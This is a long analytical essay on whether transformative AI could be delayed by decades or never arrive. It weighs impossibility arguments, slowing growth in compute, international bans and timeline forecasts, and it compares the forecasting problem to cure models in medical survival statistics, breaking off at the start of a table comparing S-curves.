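*Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a future called "AI-Fizzle". In one version, the data and computation needed rise so steeply with performance and reliability that AI isn't worth using for most jobs, and people remain cheaper and more dependable. Investors fund a more expensive generation of models because they expect it to earn more than the last. If customers won't pay enough for each improvement, investment stops and so does progress at the frontier. AI that is worth far more than it costs might then, like nuclear fusion, always be a couple of decades away.

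The claim that a transformative system would always cost too much is hard to defend, because even slow improvement would eventually remove a cost barrier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware gets about 1.5 times better and algorithms about three times more efficient. At that pace, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The pace would probably slow in this scenario, because it depends partly on investment that has largely stopped. But if a transformative system is a thousand times too expensive and its cost falls by only 10% a year, it still becomes affordable after 66 years.

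A cost barrier would therefore be permanent only if efficiency stopped improving while the price was still too high. Chips also serve phones, games and scientific computing, so the end of an AI boom would not by itself stop work on improving them. But physics does eventually limit efficiency. Genewein and colleagues list several such limits, including the speed of light and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase information. Neither legislation nor new ideas can remove these limits, so they are permanent without any further assumption.

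The known limits may well rule out some feats of a distant superintelligence, but they seem too high to keep AI below the transformative level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics can't require much more than that for human-level thought, even if engineers never get close to that efficiency. Genewein and colleagues caution that little can be inferred from the known limits about whether AI could achieve any particular thing, such as curing ageing. A shortage of power stations or chip factories could hold AI back for years or decades, but it wouldn't be a permanent limit, because people can build more of them.

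### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

If human-level AI were impossible in principle, the ceiling would hold without enforcement. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in a dialogue, so no computer program can implement such a model. Since AGI would have to be able to hold a human dialogue, they conclude that AGI is impossible.

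Landgrebe and Smith have since put more weight on a general argument about complex systems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) relies on the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same average as watching many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 is 1.05. But a typical gambler who plays for a long time gets one good round for each bad one, and 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, so the gambler loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. Almost everyone therefore goes broke, even though the group's average wealth grows.

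A machine learning system that does well on its training data will do well later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the world keeps moving away from any sample of it. On their view, no model can therefore capture human intelligence, whether scientists write the equations or an optimiser finds them, and a computer can only run models.

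But they also say that the human brain responds well to such a changing world without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So it must be possible for a physical system to cope with a non-ergodic world without a complete mathematical model of it. Their argument shows that engineers can't copy a brain by writing down everything it does, but engineers might still make something else that copes, since developers already train systems to do things that nobody could have specified beforehand.

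Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that AI will fail when tests contain only material absent from its training, and they give good reasons to distrust the usual tests. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known software-engineering benchmark, it found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove that AI lacks an ability. An unsolved mathematical problem is a much cleaner test, because its solution can't be in the training data, and AI solved several famous ones in 2026. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended world they have in mind, but that would still leave a lot of research within reach of machines.

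In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation but argue that nobody could feasibly produce it by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and needs to succeed only with a small but non-negligible probability.

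Their proof links this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that, as far as computer scientists believe, no fast method solves every case. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the puzzle's samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The answer would be "perfect" if the program beat guessing and "chance" if it did not. A fast method for the engineer's task would therefore also be a fast method for the puzzle, so if that belief is right, neither can exist.

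Van Rooij and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion about timing than their theorem might suggest. They say that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely in the short run, which they put at "the next few decades or so", and this is compatible with a late arrival. In a later Radboud University news release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This would be a lasting ceiling, at least for AI made by training.

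Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the proof. The proof requires a learning method that works on any distribution of data that a computer can quickly sample, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Applied to labelled photographs instead of human behaviour, the same proof would show that computers can't learn to recognise images, which they have done for years. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

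Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible. Human behaviour might be one of the hard cases, but someone would have to describe it mathematically and prove that it is one, and he sees serious obstacles to doing so. Even a repaired theorem would cover only AI that imitates people. An AI that doubled the rate of technological progress by designing chips and materials would be transformative whether or not it behaved like a person.

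### What the human brain shows, and what it doesn't

The usual reply to claims of impossibility is that human brains are generally intelligent and made of ordinary matter, so it would be odd if no other arrangement of matter could be. Neither group of sceptics thinks the mind is supernatural, and Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists.

They do object to a stronger version of the reply, which they set out as follows. The brain is a finite physical system that changes over time according to physical laws. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer can simulate any such system to any desired accuracy, so it can simulate a brain.

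Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic world and could not forecast that world. The objection about particles is strong against a particle-by-particle copy, but the one about forecasting is weak, because a machine could match a person without predicting the world any better than people do.

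A copy of a brain might not need to reproduce every detail. Bostrom describes a procedure called uploading, in which engineers would slice and scan a preserved brain, use software to reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the network on a computer with models of how neurons behave. Better scans and more computing power would reduce the need to understand how the brain works, though nobody knows how fine the scan would have to be. Anyone who argues that transformative AI is impossible would also have to explain why uploading, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence, would fail.

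The brain's existence does not settle whether people will ever build an equivalent at a useful price, because a design can be possible yet very hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread". Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of animal life to produce the human brain.

Price also matters because one more mind of human quality would change little in a world that already has about eight billion. Digital minds would change much more because people could copy them, pause them and run them faster, but only if each copy was cheap. An uploaded brain that cost $1 billion a year to run would refute Landgrebe and Smith without being transformative. The human brain is also no evidence that people will choose to build transformative AI, since they can decide not to build what they know to be possible.

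### A ban that nobody lifts

Governments could stop progress by banning the training of more capable systems and policing the chips and data centres that training requires. To produce a lasting ceiling, the ban would have to meet Bostrom's requirement of being global and permanent. Even a ban with only about a 0.07% chance of failing each year, or roughly one in 1,400, would have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years. Few human institutions have been that stable, and negotiated pauses are meant to end.

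Rivalry between states and falling costs would both work against the ban. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while states that refuse them lose influence, so competition favours whoever breaks the ban. If algorithms or ordinary chips kept improving, more groups could afford to break it every year, and enforcement would have to keep expanding. Nuclear power is a possible precedent. Aaronson and Barak note that many people blame politics more than technology for its unrealised potential, and wonder whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat". But some countries gave up nuclear power while others went on building reactors, and an AI ban that only some countries observed would fail.

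A ban would last longer under a world regime that wanted to preserve itself. Bostrom thinks a plateau is somewhat more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, because it is compatible with a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve the status quo. AI below the transformative level might make such a regime easier to run, since it can already scan far more messages and records than any human police force. Among the ways people could cause a lasting ceiling, this one has the clearest mechanism for permanence. It also requires such a large political change that forecasters should estimate its probability separately from the chance that some countries restrict AI for a while.

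### Stagnation, war and collapse

Progress could also end because the world runs short of researchers. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate. If each advance needs more people and the population is shrinking, progress might slow to a stop.

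For some rates of decline, a shrinking population could mean that transformative AI never arrives. Suppose it has a 1% chance of arriving in the first year, and that the chance in each later year, if it hasn't yet arrived, is proportional to the number of researchers, which falls by 1% a year for ever. The yearly chances then add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1, and the chance that transformative AI never arrives is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the number of researchers falls by 2% a year, that chance is about 61%. But if the 1% decline stops after a century, the number of researchers settles at about 37% of its original level, and the yearly chance stays at about 0.37%. Arrival is then certain in the end, though it might take centuries. So population decline could hold AI below the transformative level for good only if the population never stabilises, which amounts to a slow extinction.

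A shrinking population could impose a ceiling only if AI also contributed little to research. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if AI could do the work of human researchers, a little more than a year of growth in effective compute would multiply the number of artificial researchers by 18 at the same cost. They concede that the increasing difficulty of research might matter a good deal if AI progress stopped before AI became a useful research assistant. By late 2026, AI was already a useful research assistant in mathematics and software, so a shrinking population looks less likely to impose a ceiling than it would have a few years earlier.

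War and collapse could set research back much more abruptly. Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local, while other societies carried on, and he finds it hard to imagine a global one that people survive but can never rebuild from. A world that rebuilt in 300 years could try again, so AI would arrive very late rather than never. To keep AI away for good, civilisation would have to collapse over and over. Bostrom doubts that anything could keep causing every advanced society to collapse forever, despite every attempt to prevent it, without ever killing everyone.

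If humanity went extinct before AI reached the transformative level, AI would never reach it. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites, put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. Bostrom warns that people who write books on the subject may be unusually worried, and Leslie's figure includes extinctions that AI itself might cause. Extinction from other causes before AI arrived would reduce *p*, but it doesn't count as a lasting ceiling because it wouldn't show any limit on AI.

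### How high the ceiling would now have to sit

If one of these causes took hold tomorrow, people would still have today's AI, unless the cause was a collapse that destroyed it. The ceiling would therefore be at or above AI's considerable abilities in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues list several results from that year. AI proved, for the Navier–Stokes equations, that a smooth fluid flow under an outside force can break down in a finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers, in a form that a proof-checking program has verified. AI translated a software project of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and wrote fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system.

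Yet today's systems have clear weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, tasks with very long inputs, and robust planning, and add that models still struggle to make good decisions in interactive environments, where each action changes the situation. An ordinary job usually requires all of these abilities, since an employee has to learn from experience, keep track of a long project, plan ahead and change course when something goes wrong.

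One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof. An AI can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a manager has chosen the right plan. The most believable ceiling today would therefore be uneven, with AI superhuman wherever a machine can check the answer and less useful than a good employee where success depends on judgement. Such AI might double the pace of technological progress, and so reach the transformative level, if that progress is limited by mathematics, code and chip design, but it might not if the limits are experiments and decisions about what to try next.

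Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. If individual systems stopped improving at the level of the median human while effective compute kept growing, companies could run millions of them within a few years, dividing up problems as people do in firms and research institutes. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem such groups could solve. For a ceiling at human level to last, it would have to limit the groups too, or something would have to keep copies scarce and expensive.

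They are much less sure about a plateau before AGI. They say that the current approach might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, that AGI might take longer than a few years, and that forecasts of when progress will level off, and at what height, will remain uncertain. They can't tell whether the bottlenecks they list would slow progress or halt it for "a number of years (or more)". That could mean a long stall or a permanent one, and they give no probability for either.

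The uneven ceiling would last only if machines remained unable to learn judgement. Genewein and colleagues see an obstacle to such learning, because open-ended goals such as scientific progress give little feedback, so developers who train or test AI on them get slow and noisy results. But people learn judgement from feedback that is just as slow and noisy. Someone who expects the ceiling to hold has to explain why no machine could learn, over several centuries, what a new employee learns in a few years.

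## What could delay transformative AI by decades

An obstacle that lasts until 2060 is enough to delay transformative AI by decades, and so is a series of smaller ones that each add ten years. A lasting ceiling requires an obstacle that is never overcome.

### Slower growth in computing power and staff

Developers use computing power ("compute") both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nobody can keep up that pace for long at today's prices. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. The slowdown has not yet appeared at the biggest sites, where by Epoch AI's count the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every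 seven months since August 2024.

Rising costs are one reason to expect a slowdown around 2030. The largest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay, calculates that at the recent pace they would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It treats the 2028 figure as borderline and the 2030 figure as out of reach unless AI has passed important capability thresholds by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Training compute would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050. One commenter thought 1.56-fold a year more realistic, partly because chip production would still expand. At that rate, the second rise would take until about 2045.

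Bigger projects also take longer to build. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years, but building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before funding the next step wait longer each time. By this estimate, the trillion-dollar cluster that current trends would produce in about 2030 would be delayed until about 2035. Builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

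Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted slower growth into years of delay. They used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve according to how much compute researchers have for experiments. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates in those years, the two growth rates must be proportional:

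future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Staff growth would offset only a little of this. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 into their model. Under these projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the same milestone slips by seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown. To check the model, they compared large and small versions of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight-line relationship (on logarithmic scales) with some flattening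 at the top. If the flattening is real, the milestone for week-long tasks slips by seven years instead of two.

On their own, these delays would move an arrival from the early 2030s to around 2040. A slowdown adds decades only if the threshold is still far off when the slowdown begins. Suppose progress slows by a factor of 3.7, the figure *Slowdown After 2028* gives for compute. A threshold that was two years away at the old pace would then be about seven years away, but one that was ten years away would be 37 years away.

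### Erdil's case and the replies to it

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do every job that people can do from home. He gave about a 30% chance that this will happen within ten years.

Erdil starts from revenue because he finds it a more reliable trend than impressions of how clever AI has become. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and he takes $20 trillion as a reasonable figure for the world. If Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, its revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expects growth somewhere between these two paths, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling.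 If the first doubling took one year, the seventh would then take eight and a half, and all seven together would take 26. He cites internet companies as a precedent, since their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation.

Forecasters with short timelines often expect a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software so fast that it needs few extra chips. Erdil doubts this because experiments need compute and because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code. He still gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

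His last argument concerns the compute needed to run AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks that require a long series of actions. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much compute as the brains it replaces. He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all living brains perform about 10²⁵. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied 4 × 10²¹, roughly 2,500 times less.

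That gap would close in about eight and a half years, or around 2033, if the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for new capacity. Much of Erdil's case therefore depends on growth slowing soon. Epoch AI found hints of further deceleration up to mid-2026, but they were not statistically significant. Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from better chips, but the rest requires a rise in spending that he doesn't think will last.

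Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees about software. His median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a July interview with him. He considers data inefficiency the most plausible remaining barrier to progress, but thinks it matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. He also says AI has overcome every previously proposed barrier within a couple of years. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't settle this dispute because it rules out a software-only singularity by assumption.

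The two men are also timing different events. AI might double the pace of technological progress, and so count as transformative, well before it could do every remote job. Erdil would reply that automating research is about as hard as automating the rest. The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken that reply for mathematics, but they provide little evidence about research whose results a machine can't check. Erdil's dates also vary with the event. In a debate on Epoch AI's podcast, he gave 2055 to 2060 as his median for when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

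### A missing idea

Compute might keep growing and still not be enough. Forethought reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. If that ability needs a new method, the date depends on when someone thinks of that method. One candidate comes from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who holds that people and animals learn by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every detail. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that nobody was sure how to make machines do this efficiently.

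Finding a missing idea can easily take decades, even if nothing goes wrong. If researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding the method they need, the median wait is 23 years. If they need two methods and can look for the second only after finding the first, it is about 55 years. The 3% is invented, and the true figure would change over time. More researchers, cheaper experiments and AI assistants would raise it, while a funding bust would lower it. Methods can also change quickly, and Ord notes in his essay that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote it.

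### Busts and broken supply chains

AI investment could collapse before AI earns enough to pay for it. According to a June 2026 note on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building, which makes them more vulnerable if lenders lose confidence.

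A bust followed by a full recovery would cause only a short delay. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, spending on the largest training systems grew 2.35-fold a year in the mid-2020s. If spending fell by 90% and then grew at that rate again, it would return to its old level in less than three years. A bust would therefore delay AI by decades only if the old growth rate never returned, as happened with internet companies after 2000.

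Ord suggests that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a replacement factory would take four to five years to build. It would probably take longer if everyone were ordering the same machines at once. The delay would still be years rather than decades, unless the war also destroyed the firms that make the equipment or broke up the trade that supplies them. The frontier might also move to China. Ord thinks American export controls may by then have backfired by giving China a reason and plenty of time to build a strong chip industry.

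### Delay by agreement

Governments could also choose to wait. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its authors give a deal of this kind a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the project's call for a "verified slowdown" in July 2026.

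Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them all to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. They would then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause with AI at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

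*AI 2040* is an example of deliberate delay, but not of late transformative AI. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the economy roughly doubles every year. Judging by Ord's examples, transformative AI has arrived by then, and the governments are holding back the next stage.

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who helped to write the scenario, argues that parties to a deal like this should plan on it lasting a decade or two. Arms-control deals tend to collapse: the American–Russian START treaties held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips might need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken any ban, and would eventually let a university-sized computer train a dangerous system. Still, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely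 if the safety problem remains unsolved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and drafts a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, "potentially decades".

### This decade or much later

Patel and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours are associated with the view that transformative AI will come either within roughly this decade or much later, because developers are now moving quickly through many levels of compute and staffing that nobody has tried before. If each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to be the one that crosses the threshold, the annual chance of arrival depends on how quickly companies get through those increases. When compute growth slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, a 10% annual chance falls to a little under 3%. It falls further if hiring and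 funding for new ideas also slow.

If the annual hazard of transformative AI is 10% from 2027 to 2032 and 2% in every later year, the chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2032 is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Three more years at 2% reduce that chance to 50%, so the median arrival date is the end of 2035. After that, the cumulative probability of arrival rises very slowly. The table compares this forecast with one that has the same median but a constant hazard of 7.4%.

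| Arrival by the end of | 10% a year, then 2% | 7.4% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 47% | 37% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 63% | 84% |
| 2070 | 75% | 97% |
| 2100 | 87% | more than 99% |

With the falling hazard, the chance of arrival after 2070 is 25%, and the chance of arrival after 2100 is about 13%. The forecast includes no ceiling, since a steady 2% hazard makes arrival certain eventually. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, and much of that could also reflect late arrival without a ceiling.

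A forecaster who held this view would also have to revise her dates sharply. In December 2026, her median is nine years away. If 2032 ends without transformative AI, her median moves to 2067, 34 years away. Her view would be the same, but the period in which arrival was most likely would have passed.

The argument's numbers come from *Slowdown After 2028*. That essay also raised the possibility that training models to reason mostly draws out abilities they already have, in which case progress would depend on larger pretraining runs and on text that is running out. AI solved previously unsolved problems in 2026, which makes that much harder to believe. The hazard would also drop less suddenly than in the example. Another commenter expected a lag of two or three years between a slowdown in compute and an obvious slowdown in AI, since companies would keep learning to use what they had.

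### The shape of published forecasts

Kokotajlo's and Ord's published distributions both have the same kind of tail. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and there is a 10% chance of a wait beyond 2050. Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

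Those figures imply a hazard of about 15% a year in the term that begins in 2029, 10% a year in the following term, and no more than about 6% a year from 2037 to 2050. Ord's own forecast, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, implies a hazard of about 6% a year between 2029 and 2038 and an average of under 2% over the following 88 years, which is close to the invented example. Erdil's 30% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, by contrast, imply a nearly flat hazard of about 3.5% a year. He expects the big acceleration to come from automating the wider economy, so on his view the race of the late 2020s is less special.

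The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. An earlier median doesn't necessarily shorten the tail, however. The AI Futures Project has explained that forecasts could become less certain if AI starts to look further away, because growth in compute and labour slows in later years.

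### What has built up by the time of arrival

Slower compute growth would probably produce something like the slow climb on the invented index, while a missing idea or a strict moratorium would look more like the long stall. Both paths reach the threshold in 2060, but their stocks of unused chips and data would be very different by then.

In the slow climb, AI progress continues because developers use each improvement in chips as it comes. The system that crosses the threshold in 2060 therefore probably costs close to the most its maker can afford. Few others could copy it immediately, and the next improvement would also be expensive.

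In the long stall, chips keep getting cheaper while the method stays the same. If they kept improving 1.4-fold a year for thirty years, a training run on the scale of the $140 billion system of 2028 would need only about $6 million worth of hardware in 2058. That pace may be too hopeful, but even at 1.2-fold a year the hardware would cost about $590 million, which many companies could afford. The first team with the new method could therefore scale it up at once, and others could soon follow. Kokotajlo worries about the same build-up during a negotiated pause. He says that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. For that reason, *Plan A* has governments destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down.

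Training data would also accumulate. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that an efficiently trained model of 2028–29 could need 1,400 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while two open models from 2025 used only 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Thirty years of new writing, video and records of people working with AI would narrow that gap in both scenarios. In the slow climb, each generation of models would already have learned from most of this data, whereas after a long stall much of it would be new to a method that could finally use it.

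AI would spread even if progress at the frontier stalled. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its 2026 level would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. By 2058, firms in that scenario would have AI built into most of their work and could receive a much better system as a software update.

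## Why a flat stretch does not show which branch it belongs to

On the invented index, the long stall and the permanent stall match exactly until 2058, so an observer in 2040 could not tell which one she was in, even from perfect measurements of the frontier.

The flat stretch rules out the slow climb, in which AI would have reached 75 by 2040. But its effect on her belief in a ceiling depends on how she divided her beliefs beforehand. Suppose she began with 40% on the slow climb, 40% on the long stall and 20% on the permanent stall. Ruling out the slow climb leaves 40 against 20, so the probability of a ceiling rises to one in three. Now suppose she had split the same 20% equally between two kinds of ceiling, a permanent stall at 60 and a path that climbs to 90 before levelling off. The flat stretch also rules out the path to 90, which leaves 40 against 10, so the probability of a ceiling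 stays at 20%.

### Patients who relapse after the study ends

Medical statisticians have a similar problem. A trial follows patients after treatment and records who relapses. Some of those still well at the end are cured, and others will relapse after the researchers stop watching. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, point out that researchers cannot distinguish these two groups using the data.

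Researchers usually draw a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients still free of relapse at each time and accounts for those who left the study early. If the curve levels off at 30%, the cured share may be 30%, provided follow-up lasted long enough for almost everyone else to relapse. Yuen and Musta suggest treating follow-up as sufficient when an uncured patient's chance of relapsing after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%. They consider wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up worse than wrongly doubting it, because the first mistake gives a false cured share. They also report that existing tests control the first mistake poorly.

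More follow-up can change the answer in real trials. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates. The early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in a direction that could not have been predicted.

### A cured share that did not exist

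Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, give an example in which the standard methods fail completely. They simulated two groups of 2,500 patients and ended each patient's follow-up at a random time between 2 and 3, in arbitrary units. Both Kaplan–Meier curves levelled off between 55% and 60%. Standard tests indicated that the plateaus were significantly above zero and that follow-up was sufficient. A mixture cure model estimated cured shares of 56.0% and 53.9%.

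In fact none of the simulated patients were cured. Putter and Andersen had given both groups the same hazard rate, which rose and fell in waves and came close to zero at around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. Follow-up had ended in the first trough, when almost nobody was relapsing. When they instead ended follow-up for the same patients in the second trough, between times 6 and 7, the tests again indicated a plateau and sufficient follow-up, but the model now estimated cured shares of 25.3% and 24.8%. If the waves keep repeating, a study that ended in the third trough would find about 11%, and the estimates would go on falling towards the true share of zero.

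Real diseases may not come in waves, but Putter and Andersen's main point doesn't depend on that, since a study provides no data on what happens after its last observation. They concede that the curve looks contrived but note that many published curves fall in steps because doctors scan patients only at scheduled visits.

Putter and Andersen recommend asking what happened to the patients who did not relapse. Their example uses real data from 1,406 people with acute myeloid leukaemia who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model treats the patients who died as if researchers had lost track of them. It put the chance of a cure at 84% for younger patients and 87% for those over 30, although the difference was not statistically significant. When they counted death without relapse as a separate outcome, they found that older patients died in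 remission at about 2.2 times the rate of younger ones. Many of the older patients had avoided a relapse only because they died first.

### One world instead of thousands of patients

Putter and Andersen write only about medicine, and applying their result to AI is an inference they don't make. The comparison is also imperfect, because a trial has many patients whose relapses show how the hazard changes over time, whereas there is only one world in which to observe the arrival of transformative AI, and it hasn't arrived yet. A Kaplan–Meier curve for a single subject without the event is a flat line at 100%, so a cure model fitted to it would give transformative AI no chance of ever arriving, whether the record covered five years or five hundred. The probability that it eventually arrives is therefore a degree of belief and can't be estimated by counting cases.

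The idea of sufficient follow-up still gives a sense of how long a forecaster might have to wait. If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, it would take about 151 years for the chance that it has not yet arrived to fall below 1%. At 1% a year, it would take about 458 years. To work out the wait, she would also need to know this yearly chance, or hazard rate, which is one of the things she is unsure about.

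Putter and Andersen's alternative carries over better. Instead of giving one probability for "never", a forecaster could give probabilities for the state of the world in 2100. She might give 70% to transformative AI having arrived, 5% to civilisation having ended first, 10% to a worldwide ban being in force and 15% to none of these. Anyone alive in 2100 could check every part of that forecast. The method would identify ceilings that begin with an event, such as a war or a treaty, but it would not distinguish a technical limit from a slow search, because both would be in the last 15%. A ban also differs from death because a later government can lift it.

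### Two ceilings with the same early curve

A forecaster might hope to see a ceiling coming before AI reaches it. The usual tool is the S-curve, also known as a logistic curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling:

score = *L* ÷ (1 + 2^(−(*t* − *m*) ÷ *d*))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the year of the midpoint (when the score is half of *L*) and *d* is the early doubling time. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, so the score is very close to *L* × 2^((*t* − *m*) ÷ *d*). Doubling *L* doubles this number and moving *m* later by one doubling time halves it, so doing both leaves the early scores almost unchanged.

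The table shows two such curves on a new invented measure, with a doubling time of five years and the transformative threshold at 100.

| Year | Ceiling 80, midpoint 2060 | Ceiling 160, midpoint 2065 |
|---|---|---|
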